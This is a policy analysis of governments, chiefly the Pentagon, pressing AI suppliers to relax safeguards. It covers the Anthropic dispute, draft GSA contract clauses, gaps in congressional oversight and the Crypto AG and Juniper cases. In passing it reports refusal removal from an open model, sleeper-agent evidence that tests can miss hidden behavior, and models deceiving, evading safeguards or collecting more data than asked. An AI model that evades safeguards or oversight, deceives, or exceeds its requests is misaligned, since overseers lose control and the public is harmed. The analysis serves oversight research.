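The team then removed the refusals from a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. That is a small loss if the answers are good. These figures measure only how useful the model was to soldiers, and an overseer would also want to know how it now responded to requests that no soldier should make.

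In a January speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ quotes him. He has a point about delay, because if every adjusted filter required months of testing, troops might be stuck with a model that both sides knew to be faulty. But a review needn't take that long. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse earlier work. After relaxing a filter, a developer might need to rerun only the tests that the filter affects, while a retrained model would need a much wider set.

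## Why do agencies want control over safeguards, and what must suppliers tell them?

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to settle the question of unwanted limits by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Department of War contract for AI services. This part of the memo is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

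Such a clause doesn't change the model itself, but Hegseth seems to have wanted more than contractual permission. In February, he said the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. A department with that view will probably ask the supplier to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful task.

### The case for government control

The department's main argument is that elected officials, not AI companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth described the choice as between the commander in chief and "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but nobody outside a company votes on its usage policy, which the company can rewrite at any time.

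The argument is stronger when there are fewer good suppliers. If three or four companies make all the best models, one company's policy could stop the armed forces from doing something that Congress deliberately allowed. The people who wrote the policy wouldn't have seen the intelligence and wouldn't be accountable if the military lost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of this. He wrote on February 26 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

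Another concern is that officials would lose time if they had to phone Anthropic for an exception, as Under Secretary Emil Michael said they would have to. For example, a ship's crew with 90 seconds to respond to incoming missiles would not have time to call if nobody was sure whether its AI tool counted as a prohibited autonomous weapon.

In that example, Anthropic's limit existed only in the contract, so it wouldn't have stopped the model from working. The harm would have come earlier, if cautious lawyers had kept the tool off the ship. An "all lawful uses" clause solves that problem, but it doesn't remove a refusal trained into the weights, which could surprise the crew in the middle of an attack. An agency worried about both problems has a reason to ask for changes to the model as well as the contract.

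The department also feared depending on a supplier that might alter its product. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Thayer (2026) argues this more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do if the military relies on a supplier for critical work and that supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

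### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that, based on its training and testing, Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use. This is like a manufacturer refusing to certify a crane for more than ten tons, which doesn't give the manufacturer control of the building site. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a moral position, and a military buyer may reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't hold it.

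Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods the country needs for its defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

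Anthropic refused, and shortly before the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, under a 2010 law intended to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems.

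On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert acts such as sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term isn't a covert act.

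According to the ruling, the law required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but he sent six identical letters with no such explanation. The department's rules also required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

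The ruling didn't settle who should control safeguards. Lin wrote that the department remains free to choose its AI supplier. The department can therefore get its "all lawful uses" clause by buying from companies that accept it, and it was already turning to other suppliers. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology (MeriTalk, 2026), and a government lawyer said it intended to finish by September 30 (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*).

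Anthropic's legal status is still confusing. It brought a second case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, that court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A week after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He may have been relying on the D.C. case. The September appeals ruling upholding the designation, which Adevărul reported, probably came from that case too.

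The government had also appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the Washington ruling. MeriTalk suggested that the Supreme Court might eventually have to resolve the conflict.

### Could Anthropic alter Claude on government systems?

Within a week, the government switched from warning about interference during an operation to warning about sabotaged updates. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration on March 24, he discussed only updates. His March 2 memo had also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery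 to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments".

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector replied in declarations that the company had no access to deployed copies of its models and that those copies don't drift by themselves. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It had audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but didn't claim to have found any.

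The government's evidence of bad intent was also weak. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a defense software company about the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

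Anthropic clearly won the argument about deployed models. The argument about future models is harder, because the court relied on the department's tests of each new version, and the government submitted no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change. The sleeper agent experiments do provide general evidence that a test could miss hidden behavior if it lacked the right cue.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the department has as much reason to want notice of changes from suppliers it trusts as from one it has fallen out with.

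### What "lawful" leaves open

An "all lawful uses" clause is only as strict as the law, and the law permits a lot. In his emails to Michael, Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Location records bought from data brokers are an example. When staff had to read the records, an agency could follow perhaps a few hundred people. With a capable model it might follow millions. Each purchase would still be lawful, even though Congress had never voted on surveillance at that scale.

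The model might also go further than its user intended. Anthropic feared that Claude could collect more information about Americans than an analyst had asked for, so a lawful request could lead to unlawful collection.

The agency's own lawyers usually decide first what counts as lawful, and few outsiders can challenge their advice on a secret program. If the lawyers change their minds, the permitted uses change too, even though the contract and the model stay the same.

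A supplier's limits are a weak protection as well, because a contract binds only the parties to it. Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the department from buying a model elsewhere. The parties can also change their terms privately, and people harmed by a prohibited use generally can't enforce a contract they didn't sign. The Pentagon's critics and defenders should therefore agree that lasting limits belong in legislation, though they disagree about whether a company may set its own limits until Congress acts.

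The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. The department hasn't stressed that these officials include members of Congress, who can't decide about changes they don't know about. When an agency quietly asks for a model that refuses less, the decision moves from a company's executives to a few officials, most of whom are also unelected.

Suppliers now have more reason to keep quiet about such requests. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Lin's ruling gives a supplier that speaks out some legal protection, but Anthropic had to sue to get it and is still losing the department's business.

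### The draft purchasing clause

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set the general rules for buying AI outside the military. In memorandum M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for some uses of AI, and in M-25-22 it tells them to give vendors clear and specific requirements. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB followed it in December with guidance that placed disclosure and documentation duties on suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

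The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, is trying to turn these policies into a standard clause, 552.239-7001. It released a draft for comment on March 6, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes that dispute as part of the background. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) reports that GSA had circulated an earlier version in January, so the clause wasn't simply a response to the order.

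Contractors objected to much of the March text, and GSA published a revised draft on June 17. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for modified models.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order, using the model's commercially available features |
| Refusals | The system must not refuse because of a supplier's discretionary policies, but the supplier need not retrain it | Probably removed, although law firms disagree |
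| Declaring modifications | Within 30 days of award: any changes made to meet "non-U.S. federal government or commercial" compliance rules | Within 30 days of award: any changes made to meet "non-U.S. federal government" statutes, regulations or policies |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before changing a service provider or anything in the declaration; within 7 days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or increases bias | 30 days before any planned material change, including a new model; the same 7-day rule; faster notice in emergencies |
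| 72-hour reports | Security incidents | Security incidents, plus any known breach of the clause in the supply chain |

The ban on refusals in the March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to remove filters and instructions that enforced their own policies, but not to change the model's weights. Agencies would have received models with the same trained refusals as the public version but fewer safeguards around the model.

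Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that GSA dropped this ban in June, along with the license for any lawful purpose. Letson and colleagues say the ban stayed. Jenner & Block is probably right, because the license terms listed in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) omit the item that contained the ban in March. GSA has retreated from "all lawful uses" while the Pentagon still insists on it. An agency could regain some of that freedom by writing a very broad order.

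The duty to declare modifications would cover changes made to satisfy "non-U.S. federal government" rules, such as adjusting a model to comply with European law. Letson and colleagues take that phrase to mean foreign governments, but it could also mean anyone other than the U.S. federal government, including California. On either reading, a supplier wouldn't have to declare changes made for the U.S. government itself, such as turning off a filter for the Army.

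Many contractors couldn't confidently make even this limited declaration. Model providers "typically do not share" such information with the companies that build on their products, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition represents contractors and wants to protect them from liability, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. If the coalition is right, an agency can buy an AI service from a company that doesn't know how the underlying model was configured.

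The notice rules would help agencies most. Under the June draft, a supplier would have to describe each change and any drawbacks, explain how it had evaluated the change, and say whether the change could be reversed. Before withdrawing a model, the supplier would have to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one. The agency could then compare the two on its own work, and the supplier could no longer quietly substitute a model that made more mistakes.

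But the seven-day deadline starts only when the supplier identifies a problem, so a supplier that rarely tests its models could have little to report. Letson and colleagues point out that small shifts in a model's performance are common, and that companies will need monitoring to catch them in time.

The 72-hour rule mainly concerns security. In March, GSA required suppliers to report confirmed or suspected incidents to the agency's contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for 90 days. The June draft also requires suppliers to tell the contracting officer about known violations of the clause, including those by other companies in the supply chain. Suppliers would presumably have to report a hacker's tampering with a model as an incident, but not a change that the agency had asked for.

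The requirements may be difficult to apply to everyone in the supply chain. The June draft gives separate duties to the companies that develop a model, host it, configure it and deliver the finished service. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, called these obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may never learn that a contractor has downloaded its model for a federal project, in which case it would not know whom to warn about changes.

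GSA doesn't appear to have issued a final clause as of early December 2026. It described the June text as a proposal in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until August 3. It could next adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or through a deviation from its existing purchasing rules. A final clause would apply to GSA's contracts, so it probably wouldn't cover the classified agreements that the Department of War negotiates itself.

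### Who would learn of a change?

Under GSA's drafts, most of the information passes from the supplier to the buyer. A supplier that weakened a filter for its own reasons would have to tell the contracting officer. The officer might receive the same notice if the agency had asked for the change, but the agency would already know. The drafts' notice rules don't require anyone to tell Congress, the public or an outside safety body.

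GSA expected agencies to ask for changes. Its March draft required suppliers to provide a way for the government to "request system modifications or enhancements". Suppliers also had to make commercial efforts to carry out new OMB directives on AI when the government asked. The draft included no duty to report these requests to anyone outside the contract.

Some of the March terms would make outside disclosure harder. Any modification or configuration made specifically for the government, including a fine-tuned model, would count as a "Custom Development". The government would own it, and the supplier would have to treat it as the government's confidential information. A developer that published a system card for its government version without the contracting officer's agreement might therefore break its contract. Under the June draft, the government would still own these developments.

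Under the March draft, the agency also couldn't release a supplier's confidential documents unless the law required it. It could test the deployed model at any time with its own benchmarks, which it wouldn't have to share. The June draft also lets suppliers withhold source code, weights and trade secrets. Many of these protections are sensible. For example, test questions lose their value once a developer can train on them. But the March definition of a Custom Development doesn't distinguish technical details from the fact that a modified version exists.

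The notices could still help an overseer who has the power to demand them. A contracting officer often works in a different office from the people who use the model, so people outside a small team might first learn of an informal request through a formal notice. An inspector general could later compare the notices on file with the model in use.

When GSA asked for comments on the clause, one of its five questions was whether the clause did enough about foreign owners who might covertly alter a model's outputs or the decisions based on them. None of the questions concerned changes that an American agency might request.

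## What do legislators learn about these arrangements?

No U.S. law appears to require anyone to tell Congress when an agency asks an AI supplier to relax a safeguard. Legislators can still find out through classified briefings, audits and demands for documents. But most of the reporting they receive covers weapons, operations or spending. A relaxed safeguard doesn't fit any of these categories, so legislators will probably hear about it only if an official chooses to mention it or a member knows to ask.

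### From the request to the committee room

In the earlier example, an engineer relaxes a filter on explosives in an afternoon. Suppose the engineer works on site at a combatant command, and an officer there requested the change for analysts who use a commercial model on a classified network. The contract already obliges the supplier to help adjust filters, so nobody has to amend it. A legislator who read the whole contract would learn that the agency could request such changes, but not that it had requested this one.

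The officer's message is probably on the classified network, and the agency decides how secret the change itself is. Members of Congress can legally see classified material by virtue of their office, and some of their staff have clearances. But classification limits the audience to people on the right committee who have time to sit in a secure room, and those people can't ask an uncleared expert what the relaxed filter might let through.

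The supplier may also mark its description of the filter as a trade secret. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies can withhold classified information and confidential business information from the public, as they did in the contract papers The Intercept obtained. The act doesn't let them withhold anything from Congress, but in practice agencies apply that rule only to committees acting through their chairs, and treat a request from an individual member much like one from the public.

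Sometimes an agency may not have the information legislators want. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor its suppliers' proprietary systems. Their report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, also finds that even basic facts about the military's AI systems are "often hidden from Congress and the public". The military's AI inventories are secret, and its intelligence agencies may classify some or all of their AI spending.

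The type of contract can also make a deal harder for outsiders to examine. The Pentagon made its 2025 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic through other transaction agreements, a flexible way to buy prototypes outside the ordinary purchasing rules. Poulson explains that agencies don't have to list these agreements on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. When companies submit technical information in confidence to win such an agreement, federal law also shields that information from freedom-of-information requests for five years.

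A separate contract database does include these agreements, but it has become harder to use. In late February 2026, the government began redirecting visitors to a new site, SAM.gov, which requires a login and limits automated searches. The database also included two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to expose a flaw. The researcher reported the problem privately, but the entries were still there when Poulson wrote about them. Even a perfect database wouldn't show the relaxed filter, because contract entries record dates, amounts and a short description of the purchase, and an adjustment that costs nothing doesn't need an entry.

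The change could also go unexamined because oversight is split among several committees, and each could reasonably assume that another was asking about safeguards. The armed services committees oversee the combatant command. If the supplier relaxed the same filter for the NSA, the intelligence committees would have an interest too. Appropriations subcommittees fund both the command and the NSA, and other committees deal with the safety of commercial AI.

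In this example, Congress can remain unaware of the change without anyone hiding it. The officer got a tool working, and the engineer fulfilled the contract. If a senator later asked why Congress hadn't heard about the change, both could truthfully answer that no rule required them to report it.

### Would the existing channels catch it?

The intelligence committees have the broadest right to information. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. A relaxed filter might come up in a briefing about a new intelligence program that depended on it. But someone at the agency has to judge the change significant, and may see it as routine technical support. The armed services committees get notices of particular events, such as sensitive military cyber operations. Those notices describe the operation but don't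 have to include how any model used to plan it was configured.

Special access programs are secret projects that even people with the right clearance can't see unless officials admit them individually. The Pentagon sends the defense committees an annual report on these programs and notifies the committees before starting a new one. The defense secretary can leave especially sensitive details out of the reports and share those details only with each committee's chair and most senior minority member. If the combatant command's model belonged to such a program, the report would probably mention the program's purpose and cost. Changing the model's filter halfway through the year wouldn't create a new program, so it wouldn't trigger the advance notice that a new program requires.

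Covert action has stricter rules. The president must approve each operation in writing and tell the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases only eight congressional leaders. The president must also report any significant change to an operation. If an agency used a less restricted model to write covert propaganda, these rules would cover the propaganda campaign, but the model would probably count as one of the campaign's tools. The rules wouldn't apply to the analysts in the example, because the law excludes ordinary intelligence gathering and traditional military activities.

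Inspectors general are more likely to find the change because they can demand internal records and interview the people involved. But they need a reason to look, and an agency that is happy with its model won't give them one. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans and intelligence. In that case Congress must be told, so members would at least know an inquiry had begun.

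An employee could give legislators a reason to look into these arrangements. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal officials, according to the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes another proposal, which would give inspectors general seven days to advise whistleblowers on how to contact the intelligence committees securely. Both would help an engineer who had seen something illegal or dangerous, but they might not help one who had seen only a lawful but untested change, because whistleblower laws generally protect reports of wrongdoing.

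The GAO can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Its October review of ten military AI projects showed how much auditors can learn by questioning project officials. If a committee asked the GAO to list every safeguard that suppliers had changed since an agency last tested its models, it could probably find the relaxed filter, though only months afterward. The GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let the GAO examine the supplier's records. OpenAI's agreement had a recorded value of about $2 million, far below its ceiling, so it's unclear whether that rule applied.

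Congress has written its most specific reporting duties for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about each waiver within 30 days, according to *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long the waiver is expected to last. Classified details can go in an annex.

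This duty wouldn't cover the relaxed filter, because a model that answers analysts' questions isn't an autonomous weapon. But it shows that Congress can get prompt notice of an exception to a safety rule without making the Pentagon publish its secrets. However, the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. Under an earlier law, the Pentagon must brief the committees within 30 days of changing it.

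The same 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A model adapted for a small intelligence team could easily fall below the threshold. Even if it were covered, a modification made in an afternoon in 2026 might not be assessed until January 2028.

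### What members asked for in 2026

Without a reporting duty, legislators have mostly relied on letters. In March, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, asked AI companies what rules applied to the Pentagon's use of their technology and what they would do if the Pentagon misused their models, according to her office. Companies can choose how much detail to give in reply to such letters.

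*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained in August about the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. These measures were apparently meant to make models safer, so they are not evidence that anyone relaxed a safeguard for an agency. But an informal arrangement between the White House and a few companies can bypass the contracts, budgets and committee notices that Congress normally examines, whether it strengthens or weakens safeguards.

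Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump in October about reports that he had spent hours consulting Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They requested a closed-door briefing by November 11 on the White House's chatbot contracts, record-keeping, data access controls and any past incidents, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They argued that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act.

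The contracts that Raskin and Garcia requested might show whether xAI had supplied a special version of Grok, and the saved conversations might show which questions it answered. But the topics FedScoop lists don't include changes to Grok's instructions or filters. Raskin and Garcia also couldn't issue a subpoena by themselves, because they were the senior minority members of their committees.

Their letter also raised a U.S. strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian elementary school. Gillibrand had already called for an investigation into whether AI helped select the target. If legislators can't establish whether the military used a model to choose a target, they have little chance of learning the model's filter settings.

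Members of the majority had to ask for information too. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in October about spies and disloyal employees at AI companies, who he worried might steal a model's weights or plant a backdoor. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he requested a staff briefing, including on which Pentagon offices were responsible for countering those threats. The answers could reveal who has access to a model, but his questions weren't about changes that the Pentagon itself had requested.

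### Would the new bills cover a requested change?

Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on June 2 without co-sponsors, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). In September, she and Banks introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a third Senate proposal, Adam Schiff's HALO Act, which concerns human control of weapons.

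MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want the NSA to review powerful models before release. Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a weaker measure on insider threats in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by mid-November.

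| Proposal | What would trigger a report or review? | Who would receive it? | Would it cover a filter relaxed at an agency's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | First use of AI for a high-risk purpose; theft, tampering and other incidents | The armed services committees | Generally not |
| S. 5601 | Serious security risks; suppliers must also certify their security information every 90 days | The Pentagon, which passes acute risks to the armed services committees | Probably not |
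| HALO Act | Significant modification of the AI in certain weapons | The Pentagon's own reviewers | Only in a covered weapon, and only if the change counts as significant |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | A model's first release, or its deployment after substantial modification | The NSA | Possibly, if a relaxed filter counts as a substantial modification |
| Jackson's amendment | No particular event; the Pentagon would issue voluntary guidance | The defense committees, in one report by July 2028 | No |

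Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to naming the relevant changes. It would require suppliers to report incidents that include "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts, safety filters and monitoring systems. The supplier would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. But a change requested by an officer with the right authority is authorized, so that wording would not cover it. The same clause also lists "manipulation" without specifying that it must be unauthorized, though the word appears alongside poisoning and corruption and seems to mean sabotage.

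Suppliers would also have to report worrying behavior, such as deception or a sharp increase in hacking ability, within seven days, unless they had already disclosed it to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had asked for a model that answers more questions about hacking, it would already know about the change, so the supplier would have nothing to report and Congress would get no notice.

Another part of the bill would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first used AI for a category of high-risk work, such as lethal targeting or cyber operations against outside systems. The notice would describe the main safeguards and summarize the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send it up to 48 hours after the AI went into use. This part of the bill doesn't require a new notice when someone later changes the safeguards. If the combatant command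 relaxed its filter a month after the first notice, the committees' description of the system would be out of date. An annual briefing might correct it, but the bill doesn't require the briefing to cover individual changes.

The bill does cover later changes to some autonomous weapons. Before fielding a permitted type of weapon, the Pentagon would have to certify that the weapon met the bill's conditions and list any "substantial modification to the system's algorithms" since the last certification. Congress could extend that requirement to other models. As drafted, the bill wouldn't cover the analysts' model, and the Pentagon could argue that a filter isn't part of a weapon's algorithms.

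Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that some arms control experts thought workarounds built into the Democratic senators' bills could make the bills ineffective.

S. 5601 might indirectly require companies to report a change that a government customer requested. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts totaling at least $100 million if they, or the developer of the model they use, spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would report their security measures and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. A company that had described its filters in the original report might have to correct the description after relaxing one. However, most of this information would stay in the Pentagon. The defense secretary would have seven days to pass a supplier's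 72-hour notice to the armed services committees, but only an acute national security risk would trigger that notice.

The companies would also have to report past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Neither account of the bill mentions a duty to report changes the government requested. It is also unclear which suppliers the $100 million threshold would cover, because a prototype agreement's ceiling can be far above the sum the Pentagon has committed.

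Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require the NSA to review a model after a substantial modification, perhaps including one that an agency had requested. The NSA is reportedly using a model that Anthropic's engineers customized for it, so it could be both the customer for a modified model and the body that checks it. MeriTalk's account of the bill doesn't mention any duty to send the results to Congress.

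### The annual defense bill

Members who want to enact these ideas usually try to attach them to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to it. The committee's version for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), went to the full Senate on June 15.

The Senate version would turn much of the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for testing and human judgment and a central record of incidents, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the independent testing office would have to check that systems work against an enemy that adapts, although this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House version would create its own program for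 reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

If the relaxed filter led a model to give bad advice and someone was hurt, a record of incidents might help investigators trace the mistake back to the change, but there would be no incident to record if the model worked as the officer wanted.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a less noticed provision, Section 817, which is apparently in the Senate version. It would require the Pentagon to report other transaction agreements publicly in the same way as ordinary contracts, which could make them easier to find. The Senate committee also wants the GAO to examine the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements and its protections for whistleblowers. That review might show whether people who know about modified models feel able to speak to Congress.

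The published summaries of the two bills list no duty to tell Congress when a supplier changes a model's safeguards at the Pentagon's request. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract, Axios reported. Verification at that stage would not catch a filter that an engineer relaxed after the award.

The House and Senate hadn't agreed on a final bill by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. New committee chairs could demand documents that minority members could only request, but they would still need to know what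 to ask for.

### Crypto AG and Juniper

Governments have secretly had products altered before, and two cases suggest how long legislators can remain unaware. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They had the company rig many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Germany left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

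Journalists at The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had kept much of this from the country's political leaders. Some of Crypto's engineers had suspected the truth long before. The company fired one in 1977 after he apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines and American eavesdroppers could no longer read the messages.

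The American company Juniper Networks makes equipment that protects computer networks, including some used by the U.S. government. In 2008, it added Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted as a standard, to the software for one of its firewalls. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't guess, and cryptographers had warned a year earlier that whoever chose certain constants in Dual EC might be able to predict its output and read the protected traffic.

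Juniper used its own constant in Dual EC, but in 2012 intruders replaced it with theirs. The company didn't announce the breach until December 2015. In 2020, more than a dozen members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Juniper asking what its investigation had found. Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper had blamed an unnamed national government for the switch. The company had privately told a researcher that it added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", but it never publicly named the customer. The NSA had told Wyden's staff about an internal report on the lessons of Dual EC, but later said it couldn't find the report.

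The Juniper case is the closer parallel to the relaxed filter. A customer apparently asked for a technical change, and the supplier agreed. Congress started asking detailed questions only years after the harm had become public, and even then it couldn't establish publicly who had made the request.

The comparison fails in two other ways. Crypto AG's machines were rigged so that others could read the messages of the governments that bought them, while a model that refuses less does what its customer wants. The customer's overseers are the ones who don't know about the change to the model, and they may have no complaint from a cheated buyer to alert them. The change to Juniper's software also reached every customer who installed the affected versions, including those unconnected to the original request, whereas an AI supplier can relax a filter for one account alone.

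A hidden weakness in encryption can also go unnoticed for years because the product seems to work normally, while anyone who uses the analysts' model would notice that it now answers questions about explosives. However, outside researchers could get copies of Juniper's software, and they worked out what the intruders had done by comparing the old and new versions. They can't do that with a model on a classified network.

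## Which AI laws reach a version made for a government?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe clearly requires a developer to report that it has relaxed a filter for a defense agency. If the developer also retrains the model, laws in California, New York and Illinois may require a public report, but they largely let the developer decide whether the change was big enough to require one. The European Union's AI Act excludes purely military products, and Britain's transparency rules mostly concern software that affects the public.

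To compare these laws, suppose a large developer sells a popular model and has published a system card for it. In March, the developer relaxes the model's filter on nerve agents for one defense agency, whose medics need answers that the filter blocks. In September, it retrains the model's weights to make it refuse fewer military questions, and delivers the new version to the agency's classified network. The public model stays the same.

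### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, so a retrained copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, even if the retraining was light.

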